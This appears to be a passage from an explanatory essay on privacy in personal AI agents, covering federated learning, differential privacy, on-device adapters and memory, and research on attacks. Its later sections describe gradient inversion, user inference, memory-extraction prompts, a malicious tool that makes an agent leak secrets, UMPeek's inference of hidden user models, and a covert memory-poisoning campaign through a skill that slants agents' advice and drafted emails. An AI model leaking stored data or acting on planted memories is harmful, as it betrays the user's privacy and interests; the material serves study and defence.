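The shared model is now much too formal for Ruth and slightly too casual for her colleague. Her error is three times his because she has written a third as many emails. Further rounds would not help, since 0.5 is already the best compromise if the penalty for a mismatch grows with its square.

Real models have millions or billions of weights, so they can behave differently in different situations. A shared model could learn to reply casually to a casual message. But it can't tell Ruth from her colleague if they type the same request in the same situation.

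Sending weights over a phone connection is slow, so McMahan and colleagues had each phone do more training between uploads. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with uploading after every training step. The method works only if the phones start each round from the same weights. In their tests, averaging two networks that had started from different random weights gave a bad result, but when the two had started from the same weights, the average performed better than either network.

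They recommend federated learning for tasks in which ordinary use supplies the right answers. A keyboard predicts the next word and then records what the person typed, and a photo app can record which pictures someone shares or deletes. These records are revealed preferences, and a federated model trained on them inherits their defects, however well it protects the data. Ordinary use doesn't supply a right answer to whether Ruth should change jobs.

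### Hiding each phone's contribution

The returned weights can themselves reveal private data. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out that many word-prediction networks have a weight for each word, which changes only if the user typed that word. The changed weights therefore reveal which words the user typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the model used in Google's keyboard and recovered even the word order.

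Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. In this example with three phones, totals wrap around at 100, as hours do on a clock.

| Phone | True update | Secret numbers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | 5 | +40, +81 | 26 |
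| Ben's | 2 | −40, +15 | 77 |
| Carla's | 7 | −81, −15 | 11 |

The server adds 26, 77 and 11 to get 114, which wraps round to 14. The secret numbers cancel out, so 14 is the sum of the true updates. Each number sent to the server looks random on its own.

The scheme fails if Carla's phone loses its connection, because the numbers it shared with the others no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone split its secrets into pieces beforehand and give the pieces to the other phones. If a phone drops out, enough of the remaining phones can combine their pieces to reconstruct its secret numbers. However, a dishonest server could falsely report that Carla's phone had dropped out, collect the pieces, and unmask her update when it arrived.

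To prevent this, each phone also adds a secret number of its own. The other phones help the server remove either this number or the paired ones, but never both for the same phone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for collaborative learning, describes the same defence, and *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies paired masks to recordings of brain activity.

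The protection adds fairly little overhead. With 1,024 users and updates of about a million numbers, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking, and the protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that the phones follow the rules. They also acknowledge that a server could impersonate phones during the initial key exchange, so users must still trust the operator to some extent.

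### What differential privacy guarantees

Even a perfectly masked sum can contain a phrase that only one person typed, and the finished model might repeat it. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Let $D$ be the data of everyone who takes part, $D'$ the same data with everything from one user removed, and $M$ a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

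$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible trained models and every choice of user, and if the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one person's participation can multiply the probability of any outcome. At $\varepsilon = 0$, participation has no effect, and at $\varepsilon = 1$, it can multiply the probability by at most about 2.7. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance added to this limit, and developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of users. If a model trained without Ruth's data has a 1% chance of generating the statement that travel gives her migraines, adding all her data could raise that chance to at most 2.7% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$. The definition compares training with and without all of a user's data because protecting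 each message separately would do little to protect a secret that she mentions in a hundred messages.

To achieve this, developers limit the size of each phone's update and add random noise to the sum. Suppose each update is a single number between −1 and 1, and the noise typically has a size of 10. The noise then shifts the average by about 0.001 with 10,000 phones and by about 0.1 with 100. With Ruth's phone alone, the noise would be ten times the largest possible update, so the method needs many phones.

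Google's keyboard, Gboard, was an early large-scale use of federated learning. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported more than twenty deployed language models with formal privacy guarantees, two of which also used secure aggregation. By then, every neural network that predicted the next word in Gboard had such a guarantee, and Google planned to require one for all future neural language models in the app. Their training algorithm does not need a uniformly random sample of phones, which helps because phones typically join only when charging and on Wi-Fi.

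They state the privacy of these models with a related measure, $\rho$ (rho), which ranged from 0.2 to 2. A standard formula converts it to epsilon:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $\delta$ at one in a million, the Gboard range corresponds to an epsilon of about 3.5 to 12.5. At 3.5, the 1% chance in Ruth's example could rise to 34%. At 12.5, the permitted factor exceeds 250,000, so the formula rules out almost nothing. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be far smaller, but readers need to know epsilon to judge how strong a "differentially private" guarantee is.

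In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues at Google suggested that trusted execution environments, the hardware behind confidential clouds, might play a larger role in features that use generative AI.

### Why the personal part has to stay separate

When epsilon is small, a shared model must behave almost the same whether or not Ruth took part in training, so it cannot hold her user model. It can learn that many people get migraines when they travel, because it would learn this without her. If it also learned that Ruth gets them, her participation would have changed its behaviour substantially, which would violate the guarantee.

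The usual answer is to train a shared base privately and keep a personal part on the device. In the email example, Ruth's phone could store a correction of −0.3, which turns the shared weight of 0.5 into the 0.2 that suits her. The phone learns the correction from her emails and never sends it elsewhere. In a real agent, the correction could be an adapter, a set of memories or a small change to the model's internal activity. The mathematical guarantee covers only the shared base, so keeping the correction secret depends on the security of her phone.

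Federated preference training has the same need for a personal part. Instead of typed words, each phone uses pairs of replies in which the user preferred one to the other. The phones jointly train a reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$. In the usual formulation, the probability that a user prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers, 30% prefer detailed ones, and everyone supplies the same number of comparisons. The score for short answers settles about 0.85 above the score for detailed ones. An assistant that maximises the score gives everyone short answers, so 30% of users get the style they like less, even without any loss of accuracy from privacy noise. If the users who prefer detailed answers rate replies three times as often as the others, they supply 56% of the comparisons, and the assistant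 gives everyone detailed answers. Weighting the average by each user's number of examples favours heavy users, whose interests are no more important than anyone else's.

### A shared base and a personal correction, tested

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, built an assistant on this plan, but trained its shared base on data from simulated people instead of real phones. A language model simulated 1,000 users going through a week of activities and reacting to offers of help. The researchers used the resulting 100,000 or so examples to train an adapter for a three-billion-parameter model. Since no real user supplied data, the base needed no differential privacy, but it could learn only from behavior the language model could simulate.

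The personal part uses a technique called activation steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user rejects or ignores an offer, or gives it a low rating, the system compares the model's internal activity on the rejected text with its activity on the user's written correction. The average difference is a direction $v_k$, and the system keeps one for each of five kinds of preference, such as timing, autonomy and style. While the model writes its next reply, the system shifts its activity $h$ to

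$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \alpha_k v_k.$$

Repeated complaints increase the strength $\alpha_k$ up to a limit, and this strength fades without recent supporting feedback. This partly addresses the worry that a user model will hold a person to old preferences. But the system learns only from dissatisfaction. If a useful travel warning annoys Ruth, the agent will become less likely to repeat it, and flattery she enjoys will never trigger a correction.

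In simulation, the shared base brought most of the improvement. With it, the assistant correctly chose to speak or stay silent at 74% of moments, up from 15% for the untrained model. Steering added about 10 percentage points on kinds of activity absent from training, but this gain was not statistically significant. Changing the weights to fit each simulated user's preferences reached 91% on familiar activities, compared with 81% for steering, the lighter method. On unfamiliar activities, the difference between the two methods was not significant.

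These scores depend heavily on which model simulates the user. With GPT-4.1, which had also generated the training data, the assistant's timing score was 88%. When Xuan and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1, the score fell to 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 40% with Llama 3.1.

They also showed pairs of replies to 34 real people, who preferred the personalised one in 62% of comparisons. Because the scenarios involved invented users, this result shows that the replies were appealing, but not that they suited the people judging them. In a second study, the same participants reacted to ten storyboards, and those whose assistant adapted to their feedback reported more trust and satisfaction than those whose assistant did not. The researchers treat this difference as descriptive because each group had only about 11 people.

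### Training while the user waits

An agent that trains an adapter on the user's machine must use the same hardware for training and for the conversation it is learning from. In *LOCAL*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, and the rest must hold the current conversation, the adapter and everything training needs.

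Training also invalidates work the model has already done. A language model caches its intermediate results to avoid rereading a long conversation for every reply. Once the adapter changes, the cached results belong to an older version of the model, and mixing them with new results would corrupt its answers. LOCAL labels each cached result with the adapter version that produced it. Before switching to a new version, it recomputes the results the user is most likely to need during idle moments.

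A scheduler always puts the user's requests before training, which it can pause at safe points. In a test with 24 customer-service tasks, 95% of requests waited no more than 1.4 seconds for the graphics card, and the system still completed 34 adapter updates. The equivalent wait was 4.4 seconds when jobs ran in order of arrival, and 8.4 seconds with a more conventional arrangement that put the model to sleep, trained it and woke it up again. With no training in the background, there was practically no wait.

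This shows that continuous learning is feasible on a home computer, though not yet on a phone. It does not show that the learning is worthwhile, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the model's answers improved. The feedback is also indirect, because the local model judges its earlier replies by what happened next, such as whether the user corrected it or a tool returned an error. If Ruth thanked her agent for drafting an acceptance that she later regretted, the model would probably count the draft as a success.

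### Choosing what to remember

Storing memories takes less computation than training, but a phone still cannot search everything its owner has read and written. *From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026) presents EPIC, a system that selects what to keep. It starts with a list of the user's preferences and discards any item whose meaning is not close to one of them. A language model checks the remaining items and writes a short instruction for each, explaining when the item would be useful.

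EPIC searches these instructions when the user asks a question. It represents the question as a list of numbers $E(q)$, finds the closest preference $p^*$, and searches from a point midway between them:

$$\tilde{q} = \frac{E(q) + E(p^*)}{\|E(q) + E(p^*)\|}.$$

On four benchmarks with an eight-billion-parameter model, an average of 73% of EPIC's answers followed the user's preferences without any of four kinds of error, as rated by a language model. The best competing search method scored 54%. On one benchmark, EPIC's memory took up 0.27 megabytes, compared with 142 megabytes for an ordinary index. A Galaxy Z Flip 6 phone took about five milliseconds to search the memory and a quarter of a second to process each new item.

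Discarding items by similarity saved the most space but did not reliably improve the answers. Most of the improvement came from having the language model check the items and write instructions. As in the tests with simulated users, topic similarity alone was a poor way to choose items.

EPIC takes the list of preferences as given, which is risky when the list is incomplete. If Ruth's list includes "wants a higher salary" but nothing about her health, EPIC may keep the recruiters' emails and discard the migraine notes. When she asks about the job, it will also steer the search towards salary. The evidence that could correct the list is then missing from the agent's memory. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering can discard useful evidence, and suggest a broader search when a question matches none of the preferences well. The broader search would not help Ruth, because her question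 closely matches the salary preference.

### What a smaller model gives up

All these methods assume that a local model is capable enough to use the information it has. *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing Claude Opus 4.6, a cloud model, with Qwen3.5-9B, a local model with nine billion parameters, in two popular agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. The tests included PinchBench, a set of 23 everyday tasks involving email, calendars, research and code, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

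| Program and benchmark | Cloud model | Small model swapped in | Small model after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, PinchBench | 96.0% | 62.3% | 88.4% |
| Hermes Agent, PinchBench | 93.5% | 68.7% | 87.9% |
| OpenClaw, GAIA | 58.0% | 19.2% | 41.5% |
| Hermes Agent, GAIA | 55.1% | 22.4% | 40.8% |

Replacing the cloud model with a small one alone lowered performance by 25 to 39 percentage points. Much of the loss came from prompts, tool descriptions and settings that developers had written for the cloud model. When the researchers redesigned these around the small model, the gap shrank to between 6 and 17 points. Performance recovered less on the harder reasoning tasks.

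The paper also reports that a much larger local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3% across eight benchmarks, only 3.2 points below Claude Opus 4.6 at 83.5%. The researchers profiled the local model on machines that cost $3,499 and $4,699. On the same benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 67.4%, and a four-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 50.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer the strongest cloud model, so the gap may be different now.

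A further method raised Qwen3.5-9B to 82.3%. A cloud model reads records of the local agent's failures and proposes changes to its prompts, tools, settings or weights. The system keeps a change only if it improves results on a held-out test without noticeably reducing performance on other kinds of task. The 82.3% figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best result from three cloud models on each benchmark. The method also needs tasks with known answers, such as booking a meeting, rather than ones like deciding whether to change jobs.

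This tuning can also weaken the privacy that was the reason for using a local agent. The tuned agent runs its model entirely on the device, but if the user allows it to learn from their records, those records first go to the cloud model. Software removes names, passwords and other sensitive details, and users can exclude whole categories of data or use a larger local model as the teacher. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy the agent would lose with a local teacher.

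### Does knowing more make up for a weaker model?

An agent serves Ruth only if it works out what she wants and then does it. Suppose a local agent with access to all her records understands her 90% of the time, while a cloud agent that sees less does so 75% of the time. These figures are invented, but OpenClaw's scores can stand in for the chance of carrying out the task.

| Agent | Everyday tasks | Harder tasks |
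|---|---|---|
| Local, model swapped in | 0.90 × 0.62 = 0.56 | 0.90 × 0.19 = 0.17 |
| Local, after redesign | 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79 | 0.90 × 0.42 = 0.38 |
| Cloud, less context | 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72 | 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.44 |

Under these assumptions, the local agent's better knowledge of Ruth makes up for its weaker model on everyday tasks, but only after the redesign. The cloud agent still serves her better on harder tasks. A local agent is therefore most promising for reminders and routine email, and least promising for complicated research into a job offer.

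The calculation assumes that a small model understands Ruth as well as a large one would with the same records. The evidence on this is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model specifically to infer unstated preferences, and it beat the leading general models of 2025 at that task. With EPIC, however, larger models followed the user's preferences more often, in an average of 66% of answers with four billion parameters, 73% with eight billion and 83% with twenty billion. A small model may also recognise that Ruth dislikes interruptions and still interrupt her. In Xuan and colleagues' tests, a one-billion-parameter model identified which kinds of preference were relevant as well as a three-billion-parameter one did, but it was right about when to speak only 55% of the time, compared with 92% for the larger model.

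Accuracy scores also give all failures equal weight. If the agent fails to book a train, Ruth will notice and book it herself, but she may never find out if it overlooks the link between travel and her migraines. The benchmarks in *OpenJarvis* do not measure how often a weaker model fails in ways the user may not notice, or whether it asks questions when it should.

On a $999 Mac Mini, Qwen3.5-9B took 90 seconds to read 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, before it could begin to answer. To avoid this delay, a developer will be tempted to replace Ruth's history with a few extracted facts. Studies by Bensal and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues showed that such extracts can make a model more sycophantic, so a short summary of both sides of each conversation would be safer.

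## Attack experiments: reading or corrupting a private user model

An attacker interested in Ruth's user model could target the updates her phone sends for shared training, an adapter trained on her data, the files on her phone, the agent's conversations with outsiders, or the posts and web pages it reads. Keeping the user model on the phone helps a good deal to protect adapters and files, but does little against someone who talks to the agent or writes something it will read.

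### Training updates

The changes that phones send in federated learning come from gradients, which are lists of numbers that give the adjustment each weight needs to fit the data better. Since a gradient depends on the data, an attacker can sometimes use it to reconstruct the data, which is called gradient inversion.

Suppose a tiny model predicts a number by multiplying a private value $x$ by a weight and adding a constant. If its prediction is off by $e$, the gradients for the weight and the constant are $ex$ and $e$, up to a common factor. If Ruth's phone sends 6 and 2, anyone can divide them and learn that $x = 3$. If the phone averages in a second record with $x = 5$ and $e = 1$, it sends 5.5 and 1.5, and dividing them gives about 3.7, which matches neither record. Averaging therefore helps protect the records, but with a real model the phone sends millions of numbers, which give an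 attacker far more information.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed how to invert the gradients of large networks. Their attack starts with random data $x'$ and a random label $y'$, computes the gradient these would produce, and adjusts them until it matches the real one:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \nabla W(x', y') - \nabla W \right\|^2.$$

To recover text, the attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) adjusts the lists of numbers that represent words, then looks up the nearest real words. Starting from gibberish, it recovered three sentences from a conference website almost word for word. It worked on batches of no more than eight examples, and the paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer doubted that it would be plausible once phones averaged over batches.

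Later attacks have weakened that defence. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how DAGER, an attack from 2024, recovered text from batches of up to 128 sentences. DAGER checks whether each possible word is consistent with the gradient. As a batch grows, more words pass the check, which stops being useful when the number of tokens in the batch approaches the length of the list of numbers the model uses to represent each token. In the smallest model tested, that length is 768, so the limit is about a page of text. *SOMP* (2026), which describes another server-side attack, reports its largest gains over earlier methods on long texts and larger batches.

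Shrikanth and colleagues overcame the limit with an attack that an ordinary participant, rather than the server, can carry out. Every participant receives the shared model before and after a round, so it can calculate the average gradient and subtract its own contribution. The attacker then guesses likely sentences and checks each against the gradient. Subtracting the effect of each confirmed sentence makes the remaining ones easier to find. In one test with 128 sentences, the first pass recovered 51 and seven further passes recovered another 49. In another test, the attack recovered all 32 sentences, each up to 48 tokens long.

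Secure aggregation would not stop this attack, because the attacker needs only the average. Averaging over a lot of text does weaken it. Recovery fell to just over 40% with 512 short sentences and approached zero as the amount of text grew further. The attack is fully effective only on one family of model designs, and the models tested were small or several years old. It is a greater concern for a dozen hospitals training a model together than for a keyboard trained on thousands of phones in each round.

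Adding noise to the gradients reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tried, while limiting the size of the gradients had no effect. But in the 2019 experiments, enough noise to stop the attack cut accuracy on an image benchmark from 76.3% to 45.3%. Noise with a tenth of that variance left accuracy at 73.3% but didn't stop the attack. Setting the smallest fifth or more of the gradient values to zero also stopped the original attack and probably reduces accuracy less, though later attacks may work better against it.

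Storing data locally doesn't protect it from gradient inversion if the phone sends training updates elsewhere. If the phone trains a personal adapter, and both the adapter and its updates stay on the phone, an attacker has no updates to invert.

### Released weights and adapters

Even when nobody sees the updates, the finished model may reveal what data it was trained on. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether the model was trained on a particular text. The usual clue is that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. In user inference, the attacker tries to find out whether any of a person's data was used in training, and needs only other samples of that person's writing.

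Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested user inference on models that had received extra training on many people's text. For each of $m$ samples $x_i$, their attack compares the probability under the trained model, $p_\theta$, with the probability under a similar model that never saw the person's data:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}.$$

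Suppose a colleague has three of Ruth's emails. The trained model assigns the first email four times the probability that the other model does, the second twice the probability, and the third the same probability. The natural logarithms of these ratios average about 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling. If the average for people who took no part is near zero, Ruth's emails were probably in the training data.

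Kandpal and colleagues measured success by how often the attack ranks a random participant above a random non-participant, so guessing scores 50%. The attack scored 88% on emails from the energy company Enron, 66% on news sites, with each site treated as a user, and 56% on Reddit comments. The Enron data came from only 136 people, whose emails contained names and signatures, while the Reddit data came from more than 5,000. People are easiest to detect when they supply much of the data or write distinctively. With only one email per person, the attack still scored 73%.

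| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicate news articles | 65.7% | 59.1% | Helps only where there are duplicates |
| Allowing 5 articles per artificial test user, not 100 | 77% | Close to 50% | Needs a large number of users |
| Differential privacy for each email ($\varepsilon = 2$) | 88.1% | 64.7% | Much worse text prediction and longer training |

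The third defence protects individual emails rather than everything a person wrote. When Kandpal and colleagues allowed 1% false alarms, the attack identified 8.8% of participants with this protection and 4.4% without it. The average score can therefore improve without any benefit to the most exposed people. Their main tests used a model with 125 million parameters, and a model about ten times larger was no easier or harder to attack.

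A personal adapter is an extreme case because one person supplies all the data. If the adapter has Ruth's name on it, nobody needs user inference to find out whose it is, but her employer might still use membership inference to test whether she wrote a particular sentence about leaving. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) suggests that adapters may memorise less than fully retrained models because training changes fewer weights, but warns that limiting these changes can also stop a model from learning what it needs.

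An attacker may also learn something without a specific sentence to test. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify the subject area of an adapter's training data using only text generated with the adapter. This worked even for datasets the classifier had not been trained on. All the adapters were built on a single base model, and a subject area is much less revealing than a diary entry. But Ruth's employer would still learn something from an adapter that appeared to have been trained on medical notes.

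Outsourcing the training creates another opening for attack. *VeilTune* (2026) tested protocols meant to let one party train a private adapter on another party's data without revealing the adapter. Under every protocol, the party with the data could build a substitute from intermediate values that the protocol disclosed. On three of four tasks, the substitute gave the same answer as the real adapter at least 93.9% of the time. A comparison model that didn't use the leak agreed up to 92.2% of the time, so the leak accounts for less than the substitute's agreement rate suggests. The gap was much clearer on the hardest task, where the substitute agreed 82.9% to 93.0% of the time and the comparison model at most 72.4%. To prevent copying, a protocol must hide every value that depends on the adapter throughout training, which rules out some of the shortcuts that make these protocols fast.

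Local storage helps here as long as training happens on the phone and the adapter stays there. The protection weakens if Ruth backs up the adapter to an ordinary cloud account, shares it, or lets other people query a model that uses it.

### Files on the device

Many personal agents keep their memory in ordinary text files and load those files into every prompt. Someone who can read the files learns what the agent has stored about Ruth, and someone who can edit them can change the agent's advice. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027), a study of attacks on such agents, argues that poisoning the memory gives little extra advantage to an attacker who already controls the machine. That is true of a criminal who wants bank passwords, but less so of a jealous partner with Ruth's passcode, who might prefer to change one line about her father and leave no other trace.

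If the files are stored locally, a thief can't steal them from a provider's database along with everyone else's, but the files' safety depends on one phone and its owner's habits. The hardware-isolated vaults described earlier would reduce the risk, though they would also make the memory harder for other software to use.

Even if an agent's memory is encrypted, the operator of the server that stores it may see which records the agent opens. If the agent opened the same health record before every travel booking, the operator could learn something from the pattern without being able to read the record. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey with some small experiments, describes a system called Opal that hides these patterns. Opal works inside protected hardware and makes a fixed number of accesses for each type of operation, some of them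 only for concealment. Opal's guarantee doesn't cover leaks from within the protected hardware, and a hostile operator can still refuse to run it.

### The agent's conversations

An attacker who can talk to an agent may try to make it reveal what is in its memory. Lin and colleagues cite MEXTRA, an attack that extracted private interactions from two kinds of agent memory using only prompts. In another attack, SPORE, a malicious tool returned responses that led the agent to put stored secrets into its next request to the tool.

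Replacing the original text with a compact user model makes these attacks harder. In one experiment, storing only key facts reduced verbatim extraction of planted secrets by 64% to 76%. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites that result but shows that an attacker often doesn't need the original text. Its attack, UMPeek, infers the user model from the agent's choices.

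The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a service provider. They can't see the user's account or the stored records, and they never ask about the memory. They send ordinary requests and look for choices that those requests left open.

Suppose someone asks an agent to recommend a restaurant without mentioning diet, and it suggests vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or those may just be good restaurants nearby. UMPeek first repeats the request to see whether the choice persists. It then changes the task, for instance to arranging catering, again without mentioning diet. A vegetarian menu would support the explanation that the user is vegetarian, and a meat-heavy one would count against it. If the request had specified meat, the agent's choice wouldn't be evidence either way. UMPeek keeps only explanations with enough support and no contradictions.

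Li and colleagues tested the attack on about 49,000 combinations of an interaction and a memory system. All the tests used simulated users and the same 14-billion-parameter model, and each attack could send up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored the inferred facts with F1, which is higher when an attack finds more of the stored facts and makes fewer wrong guesses. UMPeek scored 0.619, while its strongest rival scored 0.100. UMPeek was also better at predicting what the agent would do on new tasks, though its score was still low (0.289 against 0.147).

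The choice of questions mattered far more than their number. On a smaller, balanced set of tests, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing, so a filter that inspects one reply at a time is poorly suited to detecting this attack.

The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests, UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best rival 0.180. In one case, the attacker asked about lesser-known destinations in Iceland, and the reply concentrated on places that were good for photographs. UMPeek correctly inferred an interest in travel photography from this reply. Each service had only 20 test cases, and UMPeek's lead over rivals on Google's service was within the margin of error. Each case was built around a fact that the researchers had confirmed the service remembered,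 so the results show that a remembered fact can leak, but are weaker evidence of how much of a real person's memory would leak.

Local storage does not protect against this attack, because the attack does not access the stored data. Li and colleagues also tested 25 personalised versions of the local agent OpenClaw. In every selected case, the first reply contained a choice that matched the stored preference.

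For Ruth, the outsider could be the recruiter. He asks her agent for an interview time, then for a date to visit the head office, then for a suitable training course. If the agent avoids overnight stays each time, he can guess that she dislikes travel, even if the agent never mentions her migraines. He might then stress that the job involves little travel, whether or not that's true.

### Hiding the effect of a fact

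Li and colleagues tested three defences against UMPeek as it adapted its questions. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in a reply suits the situation. The theory-of-mind defence assesses what the person asking could do with the reply. Stateful counterfactual control compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without personal information, and withholds choices when the accumulated difference becomes too revealing.

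In the table, a lower recovery score means better privacy and a higher task score means a more useful agent. The four tests measure usefulness differently, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | Average recovery | PersonaMem-v2 task | PersonaLens task | ETAPP task | LoCoMo task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
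| Counterfactual control | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much as usual against PrivacyChecker and about 90% as much against the theory-of-mind defence. Counterfactual control worked better against the attack, but it left the agent less useful than the theory-of-mind defence did on all four tests. None of its settings stopped the attack while keeping the agent as useful as an undefended one.

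There is a good reason to expect this conflict, and Lin and colleagues give a neat proof of a simple case. Let $H_1$ be a history in which Ruth can't make evening appointments, and $H_0$ the same history without that fact. A reliable agent never books an evening under $H_1$. If its bookings must also satisfy differential privacy with respect to this fact, then

$$\Pr[\text{evening} \mid H_0] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{evening} \mid H_1] + \delta = \delta.$$

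Since $\delta$ is tiny, the agent could almost never book an evening, even if Ruth were free. To hide the restriction completely, Ruth would have to behave as though she always had it.

Most facts don't require such strict treatment. An agent could give outsiders several acceptable dates instead of the best one, or ask Ruth before it makes a revealing choice. It could also use everything it knows when advising her privately and much less when dealing with the recruiter. The last option seems the most promising, because Ruth would still get advice as good as before, and the secrecy would hurt her only in dealings with other people.

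### Content the agent reads

In a prompt injection, an agent reads some material and wrongly treats text in it as an instruction. The effects can last if the agent has memory. Seo and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which a manipulated document made an assistant store an invented fact about its user, which resurfaced in later conversations. A job advertisement with such an instruction might make Ruth's agent wrongly record that she loves to travel.

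Filters can catch explicit instructions, so Seo and colleagues tried to bias an agent's memory without using any. In their scenario, an OpenClaw agent reads popular social media posts every day and summarises the comments. The attacker posts comments that look like ordinary opinions, such as support for a brand or politician. The attacker then publishes a skill, an add-on that tells the agent how to do a task, and the user installs it to produce the summaries. The skill detects the attacker's comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording and has the agent save them as notes. The agent later treats these notes as trusted background.

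| Model | Answers with the attacker's slant, clean memory | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six lighter models | 17.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 91.0% |

A language model screening for prompt injection flagged 0.1% of these comments, compared with 100% when the researchers added explicit instructions to them. Eight scanners for malicious skills and the automated checks of OpenClaw's official skill marketplace found nothing wrong with the add-on.

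The result depends heavily on the malicious skill. In a separate test with real Reddit discussions and no such skill, the share of biased answers rose only from 45% to 55% when the agent remembered a summary of all the comments, but reached 73% when it kept only comments from one side. Ordinary posts can shift an agent somewhat, but the attacker gains most by controlling which posts it remembers. Users who install few add-ons would be much safer.

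The bias also affected emails that agents drafted for their users. When the user expressed no opinion, at least 93% of the drafts favored the attacker's view. When the user had stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5.5 still weakened it in 87% to 100% of drafts. Ruth's agent might soften her objections to an employer because of comments she has never read.

Models were more resistant when they already had information about the subject. They agreed with notes supporting well-known conspiracy theories in only 28% of cases, but in 63% when invented names replaced the famous ones. Most of Ruth's decisions involve people and companies that a model has little information about.

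Ruth trusts her agent's advice partly because the agent knows her, and this attack plants an opinion among the true facts in its private model of her. Storing the memory on her phone doesn't keep the opinion out, and may make a campaign harder to detect because no provider can see the same suspicious note appearing in thousands of users' memories.

Some earlier attacks poisoned the memory of a shared agent by sending it carefully written queries. Seo and colleagues point out that an agent serving only its owner accepts no such queries. The agent loses this protection if it also answers colleagues and recruiters, as it does in the UMPeek experiments, and stores what they tell it.

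Seo and colleagues propose checking each note with a language model before the agent saves it. Their filter caught 82.1% of the planted notes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. It did worst on politics, where it caught 63.0%. If an agent wrote 1,000 notes and ten of them were planted, the filter would catch about eight and discard about 55 harmless ones. It also needs an extra model call whenever the memory changes. The researchers used GPT-4.1, but a user running everything locally would need a small model that could do the job. A label on each note recording who had expressed the opinion would also help, if the agent took it into account.

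### One fact in many places

An agent that learns from experience may copy a fact from a conversation into a summary, a skill, a prompt or an adapter. Lin and colleagues' survey focuses on this spread. They argue that protecting a fact in one of these places does little to show that it is safe in the others, and that none of the work they checked evaluates protection all the way from a fact's first use through learning to deletion.

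Masking sensitive details is the simplest defence, but how much it impairs the agent depends on how the agent does it. In one set of tests, hiding the values in retrieved memories cut leaks from 13.9% of cases to none, but the share of completed tasks fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the clues that linked one record to another left leaks at 5.6% and task completion at 19.2%, though the agent refused requests twice as often. Where a secret emerges only from combining records, removing those links seems better than hiding all the values.

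Another system, DP-MemView, adds controlled randomness when choosing which version of the memory the agent sees. In a test on invented data, it made two versions of a user's history practically indistinguishable to an auditor, and the usefulness score fell only from 0.524 to 0.506. Ordinary masking hid the difference just as well but reduced the score to 0.386. DP-MemView's privacy guarantee covers what the agent reads from memory in a fixed format, and no longer applies if the agent also consults the raw records before acting.

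Differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy more when it protects every rating that a fact has influenced than when it protects only one. Lin and colleagues trained a small preference model on invented profiles at a weak privacy setting ($\varepsilon = 16$). Its accuracy was 79.1% when they protected one rating at a time and 57.2% when they protected 16 together, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

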